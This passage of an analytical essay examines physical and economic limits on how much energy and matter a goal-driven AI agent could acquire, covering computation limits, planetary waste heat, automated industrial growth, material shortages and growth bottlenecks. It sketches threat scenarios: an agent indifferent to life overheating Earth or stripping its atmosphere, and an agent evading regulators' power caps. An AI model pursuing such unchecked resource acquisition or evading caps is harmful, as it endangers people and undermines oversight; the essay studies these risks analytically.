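Lloyd calculated upper limits on the speed and memory of a computer that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system can change from one state to a distinguishable one. With average energy *E*, the change takes at least πħ/(2*E*) seconds, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd assumed that the computer can use all the energy in its mass, *mc*², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it could perform at most 2*E*/(πħ) = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. He estimated that its memory could hold at most about 10³¹ bits, the maximum entropy of that much energy in a litre.

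The mass of a computer at these limits would have turned into radiation at nearly 600 million degrees, like an explosion under complete control. The computer could make no more than about one error per ten billion operations if it were to remove its errors without overheating. Even then, 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through it, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd offers no design for such a machine and suggests that it would have to run more slowly. For ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

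The speed limit also depends on more than energy. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes quantum systems whose ratio of computing speed to energy grows without limit as the computation gets longer. Jordan argues that an upper bound also requires assuming limits on how densely matter can store information and how fast information can travel.

These ceilings are almost too high to affect what an agent would acquire. If a kilogram of ordinary matter performed 10⁴⁰ operations per second and erased one bit in each, at room temperature it would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 160 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even if its operations were reversible, with one error per million, it would give off about 30 times as much power as humanity uses. The agent would run out of energy, or of ways to get rid of heat, long before it ran out of matter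 to compute with. It would need matter mostly for solar collectors and radiators.

In their 2025 paper, Reilly and Lloyd treat free energy, the energy that can do work, as the basic resource. Computing takes time and energy to flip bits. It also takes *negentropy*, the distance between a system and its most disordered state, which determines how many blank bits the system can supply. Because real computers make errors, the negentropy they need grows with the number of operations. Free energy supplies both the energy and the negentropy, so Reilly and Lloyd measure a computation by how much free energy it uses, and call free energy the "currency of intelligence". This gives a physical basis to Omohundro's premise that computation requires free energy whatever the agent's goal is, but it doesn't show how much computation a given goal requires.

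### How much energy there is

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives figures for energy supply, converted to watts below. The last column shows how many bits per second a computer at the Landauer limit could erase at room temperature if it used all of each supply.

| Supply | Power in watts | Multiple of present use | Erasures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present human energy use | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 1 | 7 × 10³³ |
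| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,600 | 6 × 10³⁷ |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 19 trillion | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ |

If nuclear fusion became practical, fuel would not limit energy use on Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to supply present energy use for about 25 billion years. Even if energy use matched the rate at which sunlight reaches Earth, the deuterium would last nearly 3 million years.

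Forethought combines the energy supply with better chips and software. It measures progress in effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware.

| Source of additional effective computing power | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 12, possibly more |
| Better chips, up to the Landauer limit | about 6 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
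| More chips, using the rest of the Sun's output | about 9 |
| Total | about 32 |

The software estimate is the most speculative. It starts from a guess that training a future model would take 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning, then adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for ways of improving on the brain. The Earth-based energy estimate assumes that AI's share of electricity rises a hundredfold and that solar power raises the world's energy capture 3,000 times, which would use about a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet. This estimate excludes human constraints by design, so it does not cover the effects on people.

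### Waste heat on a planet

Nearly all the energy that a computer or factory uses eventually becomes heat, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Under the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface at a temperature of *T* kelvin radiates σ*T*⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Because of the fourth power, a small rise in temperature gets rid of a good deal more heat, and doubling the temperature multiplies the radiated power by 16.

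Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, apply this to a planet like the Earth. The planet's temperature stays steady when it radiates as much as it absorbs. If its average surface temperature is *T₀* and its inhabitants add heat equal to a fraction *f* of the sunlight it absorbs, the new temperature *T* satisfies

(*T*/*T₀*)⁴ = 1 + *f*, so *T* = *T₀*(1 + *f*)^¼.

The Earth's average surface temperature is 288 kelvin, and the planet absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre. If waste heat equalled 1 per cent of that sunlight, *f* would be 0.01 and the temperature would rise to 288 × 1.01^¼ = 288.7 kelvin, a warming of 0.7 degrees. Producing that much heat would take about 60 times humanity's present energy use. Waste heat today is only 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added.

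| Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present energy use | Warming | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 0.7 K | |
| 8.6% | 520 | 6 K | Collapse of biodiversity worldwide |
| 72% | 4,400 | 42 K | The planet starts to lose its water |
| 181% | 11,000 | 85 K | Water boils at the surface |

Balbi and Lingam take the thresholds of 6 and 42 degrees from earlier research, and Nachtrieb and Smith use the boiling point as a limit on growth. The formula probably understates the warming because it holds the atmosphere fixed and omits further changes that the heat would cause.

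How much a given amount of power warms the Earth depends on its source. Fusion and fossil fuels release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, while solar panels mostly use light that would have warmed the ground anyway. The panels' extra heat comes from the roughly 30 per cent of sunlight that the Earth would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's model, perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels add only 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of power, so an agent could use 3.3 times as much power from them as from fusion or fossil fuels for the same warming. Real panels add more heat per watt, but even with perfect ones, Forethought's 3,000-fold increase would warm the Earth by about 10 degrees, well past the threshold for living things. Forethought's estimate of five orders of magnitude on Earth is therefore too high for an agent that wants to keep the biosphere alive.

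An agent indifferent to life would reach the heat limit later, because its machines can work at temperatures that kill most animals. NVIDIA's systems already accept coolant at 45 °C, which is 30 degrees above the Earth's average surface temperature. If the agent's equipment still worked on a planet at 100 °C, it could dissipate about 21 times as much heat as an agent that stopped at 6 degrees of warming. An agent with no use for air could also remove the greenhouse gases and clouds that trap heat. At 288 kelvin the Earth's surface radiates 390 watts per square metre, but those gases and clouds reduce the net loss to 238. Without them, the agent could dissipate nearly 4,000 times humanity's present energy use with no warming.

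Waste heat therefore limits what an agent can do on one planet, but this limit gives people little protection, because life on the surface would overheat before the agent's machines did. Redwood Research worries about an industrial expansion that boils the oceans. Such an expansion would not require a hostile agent, only abundant energy and equipment that tolerates heat. An agent could avoid the problem by moving its industry into space. It would have a reason to do so once the Earth became too hot for its machines, but that would be too late for the inhabitants.

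### Hot radiators and cold ones

In space, an agent can get rid of more heat by building more radiators, but these take matter. Suppose it has a fixed radiator area *A*. At temperature *T* the radiator gets rid of *A*σ*T*⁴ watts, and each erasure gives off at least *kT* ln 2 joules, so the number of erasures per second is at most about

*A*σ*T*⁴/(*kT* ln 2) = *A*σ*T*³/(*k* ln 2).

The maximum rate of bit erasure per square metre of radiator rises as the cube of the temperature. At 300 kelvin, a square metre allows about 1.6 × 10²³ erasures per second and radiates 460 watts. At 600 kelvin it allows eight times as many erasures but radiates 16 times the power, so each joule allows only half as many. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) shows that the exact rate is a third higher at every temperature, because radiation carries away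 more entropy than its power divided by its temperature. An agent with plenty of energy and few radiators should therefore run them hot, while one with little energy and plenty of matter should use a larger radiating area at a lower temperature.

Running computers colder soon brings small returns. With a fixed supply of power, temperature falls only as the fourth root of the radiator area, so halving the temperature to double the computation takes 16 times the area. By Wright's formula, a Dyson shell at ten times the Earth's distance from the Sun would compute only 3.3 times as fast as one at the Earth's distance, despite having 100 times the area. *Dyson Spheres* (2020) also finds strongly diminishing returns to building larger, colder shells. Wright concludes that if matter is scarce, the best design is usually a very small, hot shell close to the star.

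An agent that has enclosed one star therefore gains little by putting more matter around it, but it could use that matter to enclose another star and double its power supply.

### Does a ceiling on efficiency weaken the motive to acquire?

An agent can get more computation by using energy more efficiently or by acquiring more of it. While its chips are 3 million times less efficient than the Landauer limit allows, it could improve its chips or software instead of building more power stations. Doubling efficiency gives as much extra computation as doubling the energy supply, so the agent should do that first if it takes less effort. An agent might therefore acquire less energy than its demand for computation suggests, for as long as improving efficiency is easier.

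This restraint exists because chips can still become more efficient. After about 22 doublings of efficiency, they will reach the limit on computation per joule, at least for computers that erase bits. The agent can then get more computation only by using more energy, so the limit gives it a reason to acquire more.

How strong this reason is depends on the shape of the agent's goal. If each joule provides *e* units of computation and the agent uses *E* joules, it gets *eE* units of computation.

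An agent with a linear goal values *eE* itself, so each joule is worth *e*. A joule used at the Landauer limit is therefore worth 3 million times as much to it as a joule used in a present-day chip. The limit weakens the agent's motive to acquire energy in one sense, because each joule would be worth even more if efficiency were unlimited. But it would stop the agent from acquiring energy only if a joule cost more than it was worth at the limit. Companies already find it worthwhile to build data centres with chips 3 million times less efficient than the limit allows.

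For a logarithmic goal, the value is ln(*eE*) = ln *e* + ln *E*, so the marginal return to energy *E* is 1/*E* regardless of the efficiency *e*.

A ceiling on computation per unit of energy can make an agent acquire more energy, most clearly when its goal saturates. In the earlier table, the saturating agent stopped at 27.6 units when the price was one trillionth per unit. If those are units of energy, and each could provide a thousand times as much computation, the agent would stop at 0.035 units. A ceiling that rules out this improvement therefore makes the agent want about 800 times as much energy.

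Reversible computing has no fixed limit on computation per joule, so an agent with good enough reversible computers could perhaps make a small energy supply last a very long time. But the circuits would have to run more slowly, so the agent would need more of them and would want more matter to build them. Earley derives how the maximum computing rate of a single spherical computer grows with its size. If the computer erases bits, the maximum rate is proportional to its surface area, because all its power must enter and all its heat must leave through the surface. If it is reversible, the maximum rate is proportional to √(area × volume). The formula √(*N* × power) gives the same result if the number of circuits, *N*, grows with the volume and the power grows with the surface area.

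If the radius doubles, the sphere contains eight times as much matter, but the ordinary computer runs only four times as fast and the reversible one 5.7 times as fast. In both, each additional kilogram therefore adds less speed than the last. An agent could avoid much of this loss by building several smaller computers some distance apart, if they didn't need to exchange data quickly.

Heat can remove an agent's reason to acquire more of a particular resource in a particular place. If a planet is already as hot as the agent's machines can stand, another tonne of deuterium fuel is worthless to the agent unless it can be shipped elsewhere. The agent would instead want a way to lose heat or move somewhere colder.

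*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses physical limits to argue for safety. It examines when a self-improving AI system's capability could grow to infinity in a finite time, and shows that limits on a facility's power, cooling and data transfer can rule this out. Efficiency ceilings matter to this argument because a fixed power supply multiplied by a maximum efficiency gives a maximum rate of computation. That rate can still be large, since a 100-megawatt facility at the Landauer limit could perform about 4 million times as many operations per second as NVIDIA's present design.

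The argument also depends on the cap on power holding. Jafari and colleagues propose that operators and regulators impose such caps, which is reasonable as long as the system cannot get power elsewhere. If it can, it has more reason to evade the cap as its efficiency approaches the limit, because using more power is then the only way to get more computation.

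## How fast an automated economy could expand

A cap on a facility's power does little to restrain an agent that can build its own power stations. How fast it could build them depends on the factories that make solar panels, the machines in those factories, and the factories that make the machines. At present this chain also needs human workers, whom factories can't produce. If robots and AI systems could do all the work, an economy could produce everything it needed to expand, including its workers. In the article series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates how fast such an economy could grow.

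### Machines that make machines

The calculation starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The US government's tables for 2017 cover about 400 industries, and companion tables record each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out. Binder uses these tables to calculate the *von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to compute it.

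Suppose an economy makes only machines and solar panels. Making one machine takes a year's use of one machine and two panels. Making one panel takes a year's use of half a machine and one panel. If the economy has 100 machines and 200 panels, it can use half of each to make machines and the other half to make panels. After a year it has 50 new machines and 100 new panels, so both stocks have grown by 50 per cent.

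No other division of the work gives faster growth. If a machine is worth two panels, the equipment for making one machine a year is worth four panels, and the equipment for making one panel a year is worth two. In both cases a year's output is worth half as much as the equipment that makes it, so existing equipment can add at most 50 per cent to its total value in a year. If new equipment starts work as soon as it is ready, growth compounds continuously at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the economy doubles in (ln 2)/0.5, or about 1.4 years. If a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, the rate falls to 0.4.

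An economy with the wrong mix of machines and panels can't start growing at full speed. If it had 100 machines and only 50 panels, it would have to spend a year making 50 panels and another year making 100 more, with many of its machines idle, before it could grow by 50 per cent a year.

With 400 industries the arithmetic is longer but the idea is the same. Let *x* list the output of every industry, and let the tables *A*, *D* and *K* give the materials that this output uses up, the replacements for worn-out equipment, and the equipment it requires. Binder looks for the mix *x* and the growth rate *g* that satisfy

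*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*.

Everything the economy makes goes into materials, replacements or new equipment, and nothing is left for anyone to consume.

### About a year with the methods of 2017

Binder replaces each worker with computing power and, for physical jobs, a share of a robot. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock at a job that pays $30 an hour earns back its price in about six weeks. The table gives results for plants that run day and night except during maintenance. Each row adds one assumption to those in the rows above it.

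| Added assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Building and installing equipment takes time | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The cost of robots and computers has little effect on the doubling time. Even if both cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row would rise only to 1.5 years. Growth is limited mostly by how quickly the economy can produce ordinary machinery and buildings. In the fastest-growing mix of output, machinery makes up 17 per cent of the total, compared with 1 per cent today.

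The result does not depend much on the choice of country, since a coarser calculation for other rich economies gives similar rates. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter account of the work, Binder mentions that Leontief, the economist who developed input-output tables, used them in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. That is good evidence that the tables describe a familiar economy well, but weaker evidence that they would describe an economy with sixteen times as large a share of machinery, in which some industries would have to expand far beyond anything in the data.

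The present economy has the wrong mix, like the economy with too few panels. Binder estimates that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation, and about two years to double again. Growth could also start from a very small base. In a simplified version of the model, investors who put only 0.1 per cent of national income into self-expanding factories would double the economy's output in about twelve years. An agent that started with a thousandth of a rival's capital would be only about ten doublings behind.

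An automated economy should grow faster with methods designed for robots than with methods designed for people. Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months for an economy that uses only existing or historical techniques but chooses them to suit cheap robot labour. Such an economy would need no offices, would build cheaper equipment that wore out sooner, and would bring back some old methods. For example, when labour is cheap and a shortage of machinery limits growth, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery is a better investment than a modern one with five workers and a lot of machinery.

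Delays matter more as growth speeds up. If equipment takes τ years to go into service, and the economy would otherwise grow at rate *r*, its actual growth rate *g* satisfies *g* = *r*e^(−*g*τ). In the example with machines and panels, *r* is 0.5, and a delay of six months reduces growth to 0.41. If the equipment were ten times as productive, *r* would be 5, but the same delay would reduce growth to 1.9, which is less than five times 0.41.

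The yearly doubling also depends on burning fossil fuels. Before accounting for delays and consumption, the fossil-fuelled economy in the table grows at 0.79 a year. Binder calculates that the same economy would grow at 0.45 if it ran on solar panels and batteries at the costs expected for 2030, and at 0.50 on nuclear power. The doubling time rises from 0.9 years to about 1.5 with solar power and 1.4 with nuclear. The solar figure allows for only four hours of storage, which would not last through a night, so an economy with no other source of power would need more batteries and grow more slowly.

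### Energy payback time

Solar power slows this economy because current panels take so much energy to make. The *energy payback time* of a power system is the time it takes to produce the energy used to build it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. Ten such panels supply enough energy to make at most one new panel a day, even if nothing else limits production, so the number of panels grows by at most 10 per cent a day. With a payback time of *T*, the growth rate can't exceed 1/*T*, and the doubling time can't be shorter than *T* ln 2, or about 0.7*T*.

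Power generation with today's solar panels has a payback time of about 1.6 years, counting the whole supply chain. That is longer than in any other industry, and it limits the growth rate of a solar-powered economy to 0.64 per year.

Solar panels could be much lighter. Most of a present-day panel's mass helps it survive 25 years outdoors, which is a waste in an economy that doubles every few weeks. To estimate how much faster energy production could grow with better technology, Binder's series uses a solar power system designed to last one year. Its panels are plastic films that weigh about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would roll out on the ground and staple down. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. Aluminium lines carry the power.

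A version with overnight storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission takes about 0.90 megajoules to build for every watt it delivers on average. The panels account for 0.15 megajoules of this, the batteries for 0.17, and the cables, converters and power lines for 0.57. One watt is one joule per second, so the system takes 0.90 million seconds, or 10.4 days, to generate the energy used to build it. This would take 4.3 days without long-distance transmission and 28 days with 3,000 kilometres of it. Even if industry could make every material with the least energy that thermodynamics allows, the 1,000-kilometre system would take 3.4 days.

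The factories take energy to build as well. An economy that expands quickly has little time to spread that energy over their output, because at a growth rate of *g* per day the average factory is only 1/*g* days old. For example, a cell for smelting aluminium takes as much energy to build as the aluminium it makes embodies in 16 days. If the economy grows by 5 per cent a day, the average cell is 20 days old, so building the cells adds 80 per cent to the energy cost of the aluminium. Over all the processes in the supply chain, the payback time becomes

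*T* = 10.4 + 154*g* days.

The growth rate *g* can't exceed 1/*T*, where *T* is the payback time. With a payback time of 18.7 days, the fastest possible growth is 5.4 per cent a day, which gives a doubling time of 13 days.

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to build the solar system | 7 days |
| The same, with delays in processing materials | 9 days |
| Energy to build the system and its factories | 13 days |
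| The same, with delays in processing and in building the factories | 16 days |

The bound stays between about ten days and a month across versions with and without storage and long-distance transmission, even when transport between steps takes up to twelve days.

Some of the technology is unproven. Nobody yet makes the solar cells at scale, and a catalyst in the batteries has worked for hundreds of hours but would have to last a year. Claude estimated many of the figures for factories. However, a calculation using the capital requirements of today's factories also gives a doubling time of about a month before accounting for delays, so the conclusion that energy supply could double within weeks does not rest on those estimates alone.

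The payback calculation does not show that a whole economy could double in weeks, because it leaves out the robots, vehicles and computer chips that the economy would also have to multiply. These have long supply chains and complicated manufacturing processes, and no comparable estimate exists of how fast their production could expand. In one version of the input-output model, making energy free raises the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then become the limit. At that rate, the economy would still take more than five months to double.

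### Which materials run short

Binder finds that oil would be the first serious shortage if growth continued with present methods. Building a second economy the size of today's would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain. An economy five times the present size would need more oil than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would allow much more growth, but burning it would be catastrophic for the climate.

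Metals are less of a problem because mining uses little of the economy's capital and manufacturers can often substitute one metal for another. Copper miners now dig ore that contains about 0.5 per cent copper, compared with 2 per cent in 1900. In an economy ten times as large, they would have to dig ore with about 0.15 per cent, and a tonne of copper would take more than three times as much mining capital. Below about 0.1 per cent, the copper is scattered through the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, and it makes up 8 per cent of the Earth's crust.

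The lightweight solar system needs other materials. The next table compares the amounts it needs with reserves, the known deposits that are currently worth mining. One terawatt is a trillion watts, and humanity now uses about 20 terawatts.

| Material | Needed for 100 terawatts, in million tonnes | For 1,000 terawatts | Reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
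| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6 |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 140 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 |

Caesium and iodine would run short first, when the solar power system supplies three or four times as much power as humanity now uses. Iodine is also available from seawater at a higher price, and designers could probably find a solar cell that needs no caesium. Tin and nickel reserves would run out before the system reached 1,000 terawatts. Covering all the land on Earth with the system would supply about 6,000 terawatts but require more than five billion tonnes of copper, several times the known deposits.

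These shortages would force an agent to change its designs or pay more for materials, and they might slow it down, but they would not stop it early. By the time copper was scarce, the agent would be using dozens of times as much energy as humanity does now, on land where people live and grow food.

### From a calculation to a production line

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar use simpler methods and also estimate about a year for the first doublings. One method compares the annual output of American manufacturing with the value of its buildings and equipment. The output is worth about half as much, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and round-the-clock operation and better management would shorten it. The other method starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year. It could pay for itself in five months, but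 including the cost of new factories to build robots that quickly raises the estimate to about a year.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robot makers gain experience. In many industries, costs halve after cumulative production has doubled between one and ten times; for the American economy as a whole, the figure is about three. Since robots that are twice as easy to make can multiply twice as fast, they expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. They use biology to estimate an upper limit on speed. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats can do so in about six weeks. This shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but rats find their food ready-made, while robots need manufactured parts such as computer chips.

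Robot production is small and grows unevenly. According to Davidson and Hadshar, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many robots manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast yearly production was growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
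|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The figure for humanoids is a poor guide to the future, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Denain and Rivière therefore also consider what would limit a sudden expansion. The tightest constraint is the supply of precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Existing factories make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if none go to other products. If demand took off at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. New factories take six to nine months to build in China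 and usually two years or more in the West.

As a rough check, Binder compares Epoch AI's figures with the input-output model, which has about 20 million robots in operation four years after full automation. The two estimates are of similar size, but Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories and mostly leave out robots that build robots, while Binder assumes full automation from the start. Agreement over the first few years therefore does not test the part of Binder's model that produces yearly doublings.

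All of Binder's growth rates describe how fast an economy could grow if its machines could perform every necessary task and its owners chose to expand it. The person who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder does give a reason to expect one. A country that allowed such growth would soon be much richer and stronger than one that didn't, so a ban would have to cover the whole world and last. This is a forecast about politics, and the input-output tables support it only by showing how much a country could gain.

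### Counting the doublings

Twelve doublings would multiply humanity's energy use by about 4,100, bringing it to nearly half of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and a thirteenth would bring it to almost all of that sunlight. The Sun gives out about 2.2 billion times as much energy as the Earth receives, so using its whole output would take another 31 doublings.

| Doubling time | 13 doublings, to the Earth's sunlight | 44 doublings, to the Sun's output |
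|---|---|---|
| 35 years (growth of 2 per cent a year) | 455 years | 1,540 years |
| 2 years | 26 years | 88 years |
| 1 year | 13 years | 44 years |
| 16 days | 7 months | 2 years |

The last row only illustrates the arithmetic, because 16 days is a bound on energy systems, not an estimate for an economy. The last column also assumes that industry grows as fast in space as on the ground, which cannot be confirmed from any input-output table. If Davidson and Hadshar are right about acceleration, the first 13 doublings could go faster than the third row suggests. They would take less than six years if the first took one year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings.

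An economy that doubles at a steady pace reaches its limits suddenly. When it uses 3 per cent of the Earth's sunlight, it is five doublings away from using all of it. If its energy comes from fusion or fossil fuels, the Earth would become too hot for living things sooner, after energy use has doubled about nine times from today's level.

### Does fast growth destroy its own base?

Some writers on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations if they are common, argue that growth of this kind ends in collapse. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, start from the finding that many properties of cities, including wages, patents and energy use, grow faster than their populations. In the model they use, a city of *N* people produces resources in proportion to *N*^β, where β is about 1.2, and its population grows according to

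d*N*/d*t* = (*Y*/*E*)*N*^β − (*R*/*E*)*N*.

Here *Y* sets the scale of production, *R* is what it takes to maintain one person, and *E* is what it takes to add one. Growth would be exponential if β were 1, but with β above 1 it keeps accelerating, and the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. Real supplies are finite, so the city collapses unless an innovation resets its growth before then.

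Each reset delays the next crisis by less time than the one before, because the interval between crises is proportional to 1/*N*^(β−1). With β at 1.2, the interval halves whenever the population grows 32-fold. Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into a single city, which would eventually reach "asymptotic burnout," when crises arrive faster than it can innovate.

Binder's economy has a β of 1, because two identical sets of factories make exactly twice as much as one, so it doesn't face this schedule of crises. Davidson and Hadshar's economy is closer to Wong and Bartlett's, since a growth rate that doubles with every eightfold expansion corresponds to a β of about 1.33. But its growth can't become infinitely fast, because energy systems take at least some days to produce as much energy as was used to build them. Once growth reached that limit, it would be exponential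 until the economy was using all the available sunlight, and would then slow down or stop. The economy need not collapse at that point, because it could collect the same amount of sunlight each year if it kept its equipment in repair.

*Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, a published comment on Wong and Bartlett's paper, argues that they underestimate the chance that a civilisation would keep growing, with periods of reorganisation along the way. Their central step is also a conjecture, because they infer how a connected planet would behave from evidence for β that comes from individual cities.

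The argument for collapse is stronger when an economy depends on a resource that runs out. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that exponential growth in the use of a planet's resources can't last, because the planet is finite and sunlight arrives at a constant rate. Human populations that outgrew their resources have sometimes collapsed, and the paper gives Easter Island as an example. Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that fast-growing civilisations may collapse before they fill the galaxy or soon afterwards, which would explain why we see none.

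But they accept that a civilisation could in principle grow fast and then slow down in time. We don't see such a civilisation, so they think none has done this, but they acknowledge many other explanations, including that intelligent life may be rare. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) discusses a further case, in which a civilisation grows exponentially at its frontier and levels off wherever it reaches local limits, so it would never have to choose between expanding and staying within its resources.

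### Would an agent that saw the limit go past it?

Suppose the paperclip maker lives in a valley with a stream that can power 100 machines forever and a coal seam that can power one machine for 400 years, or 400 machines for one year. Each machine takes 300 clips to build and makes 200 clips a year, so the coal yields 80,000 clips however fast the agent burns it. If the agent builds 400 extra machines to burn the coal in a year, it uses 120,000 clips to build them, and they then stand idle. This acquisition is self-defeating because the agent ends up with 40,000 fewer clips than if it had left the coal alone.

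An agent that knew the size of the coal seam and had ten years to run would instead build 40 extra machines, burn the coal over the whole period and gain 68,000 clips. An observer might call it a collapse when the coal ran out and the machines stopped, but the agent would have planned this from the start.

If an economy doubles every year and each plant takes two years to build, three plants are under construction for every one in operation. An agent that stopped ordering only when it had as many working plants as it could use would end up with four times that number. It could easily avoid this by counting unfinished plants when deciding whether to order more.

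A limit is harder to allow for when its position is uncertain. Suppose each attempt by an agent to double its holdings has a 40 per cent chance of destroying everything it has. An agent with a linear goal would accept the gamble, because a 60 per cent chance of doubling gives an expected 1.2 times its current holdings. It would accept the next such gamble for the same reason. After ten gambles, its expected holdings would be about six times what it started with, but it would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of having anything left. An agent with a logarithmic goal would refuse the first gamble, and so would an agent with a saturating goal that had already achieved most of what it wanted. Whether a far-sighted agent ruins itself can therefore depend on the shape of its goal.

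Wong and Bartlett also think that foresight can prevent collapse. A civilisation that understands where it is heading may have time to give up growth and aim for stability, a change they call a homeostatic awakening. They add that collapse could come before the civilisation understands the danger. A single agent has an advantage because it can act on what it learns without persuading anyone else. In an economy with many owners, each might see that the coal was running out and still burn it quickly, because a neighbour would take whatever was left.

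## Economic bottlenecks and harder research

Binder's yearly doubling requires machines that can do every job the factories need. Many economists expect AI to raise growth far less than that. They think some jobs will stay hard to automate and hold back all the others, and that new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If they are right, total output will grow more slowly than Binder calculates, or stop growing at a lower level. Neither outcome would settle how much of that output one agent could acquire.

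### Cost disease and weak links

A Beethoven string quartet takes four musicians as long to play today as it did two centuries ago. Factories have become far more productive and pay higher wages, so concert halls must pay musicians more to keep them, and tickets have become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As goods from fast-improving industries get cheaper, people tend to spend a smaller share of their income on them, and growth depends increasingly on the industries that hardly improve.

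Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019. In their model, growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but bottlenecks may hold it back until then. In lecture slides, Charles Jones (2025) describes the constraint as whatever is essential but hard to improve. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such tasks weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* For example, the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, and better parts elsewhere could not have made up for that.

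Their model uses a standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function. If *Yᵢ* is the output of task *i* and *αᵢ* is its importance, total output is

*Y* = [*α₁Y₁*^((σ−1)/σ) + … + *αₙYₙ*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if the output of all tasks but one is unlimited.

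With σ at 0.5, both exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(*α₁*/*Y₁* + … + *αₙ*/*Yₙ*). Suppose an economy has 20 equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, so that total output is also 1. Machines then take over 19 of them, while people keep doing the twentieth with the same output as before.

| Output of each automated task | Total output | Share of spending on the last task |
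|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 98% |
| Unlimited | 20 | 100% |

Automating 95 per cent of tasks without limit therefore raises output at most 20-fold. The last column shows the cost disease, in which the one task that doesn't improve takes up almost all spending.

If tasks that account for a share *s* of spending become unlimited, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so at σ = 0.5 unlimited software would add only about 2 per cent to output. Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. The formula then gives a rise of 19 per cent at σ = 0.3, 50 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 238 per cent at σ = 0.75. If σ were 1 or more, a single unlimited task would make output unlimited.

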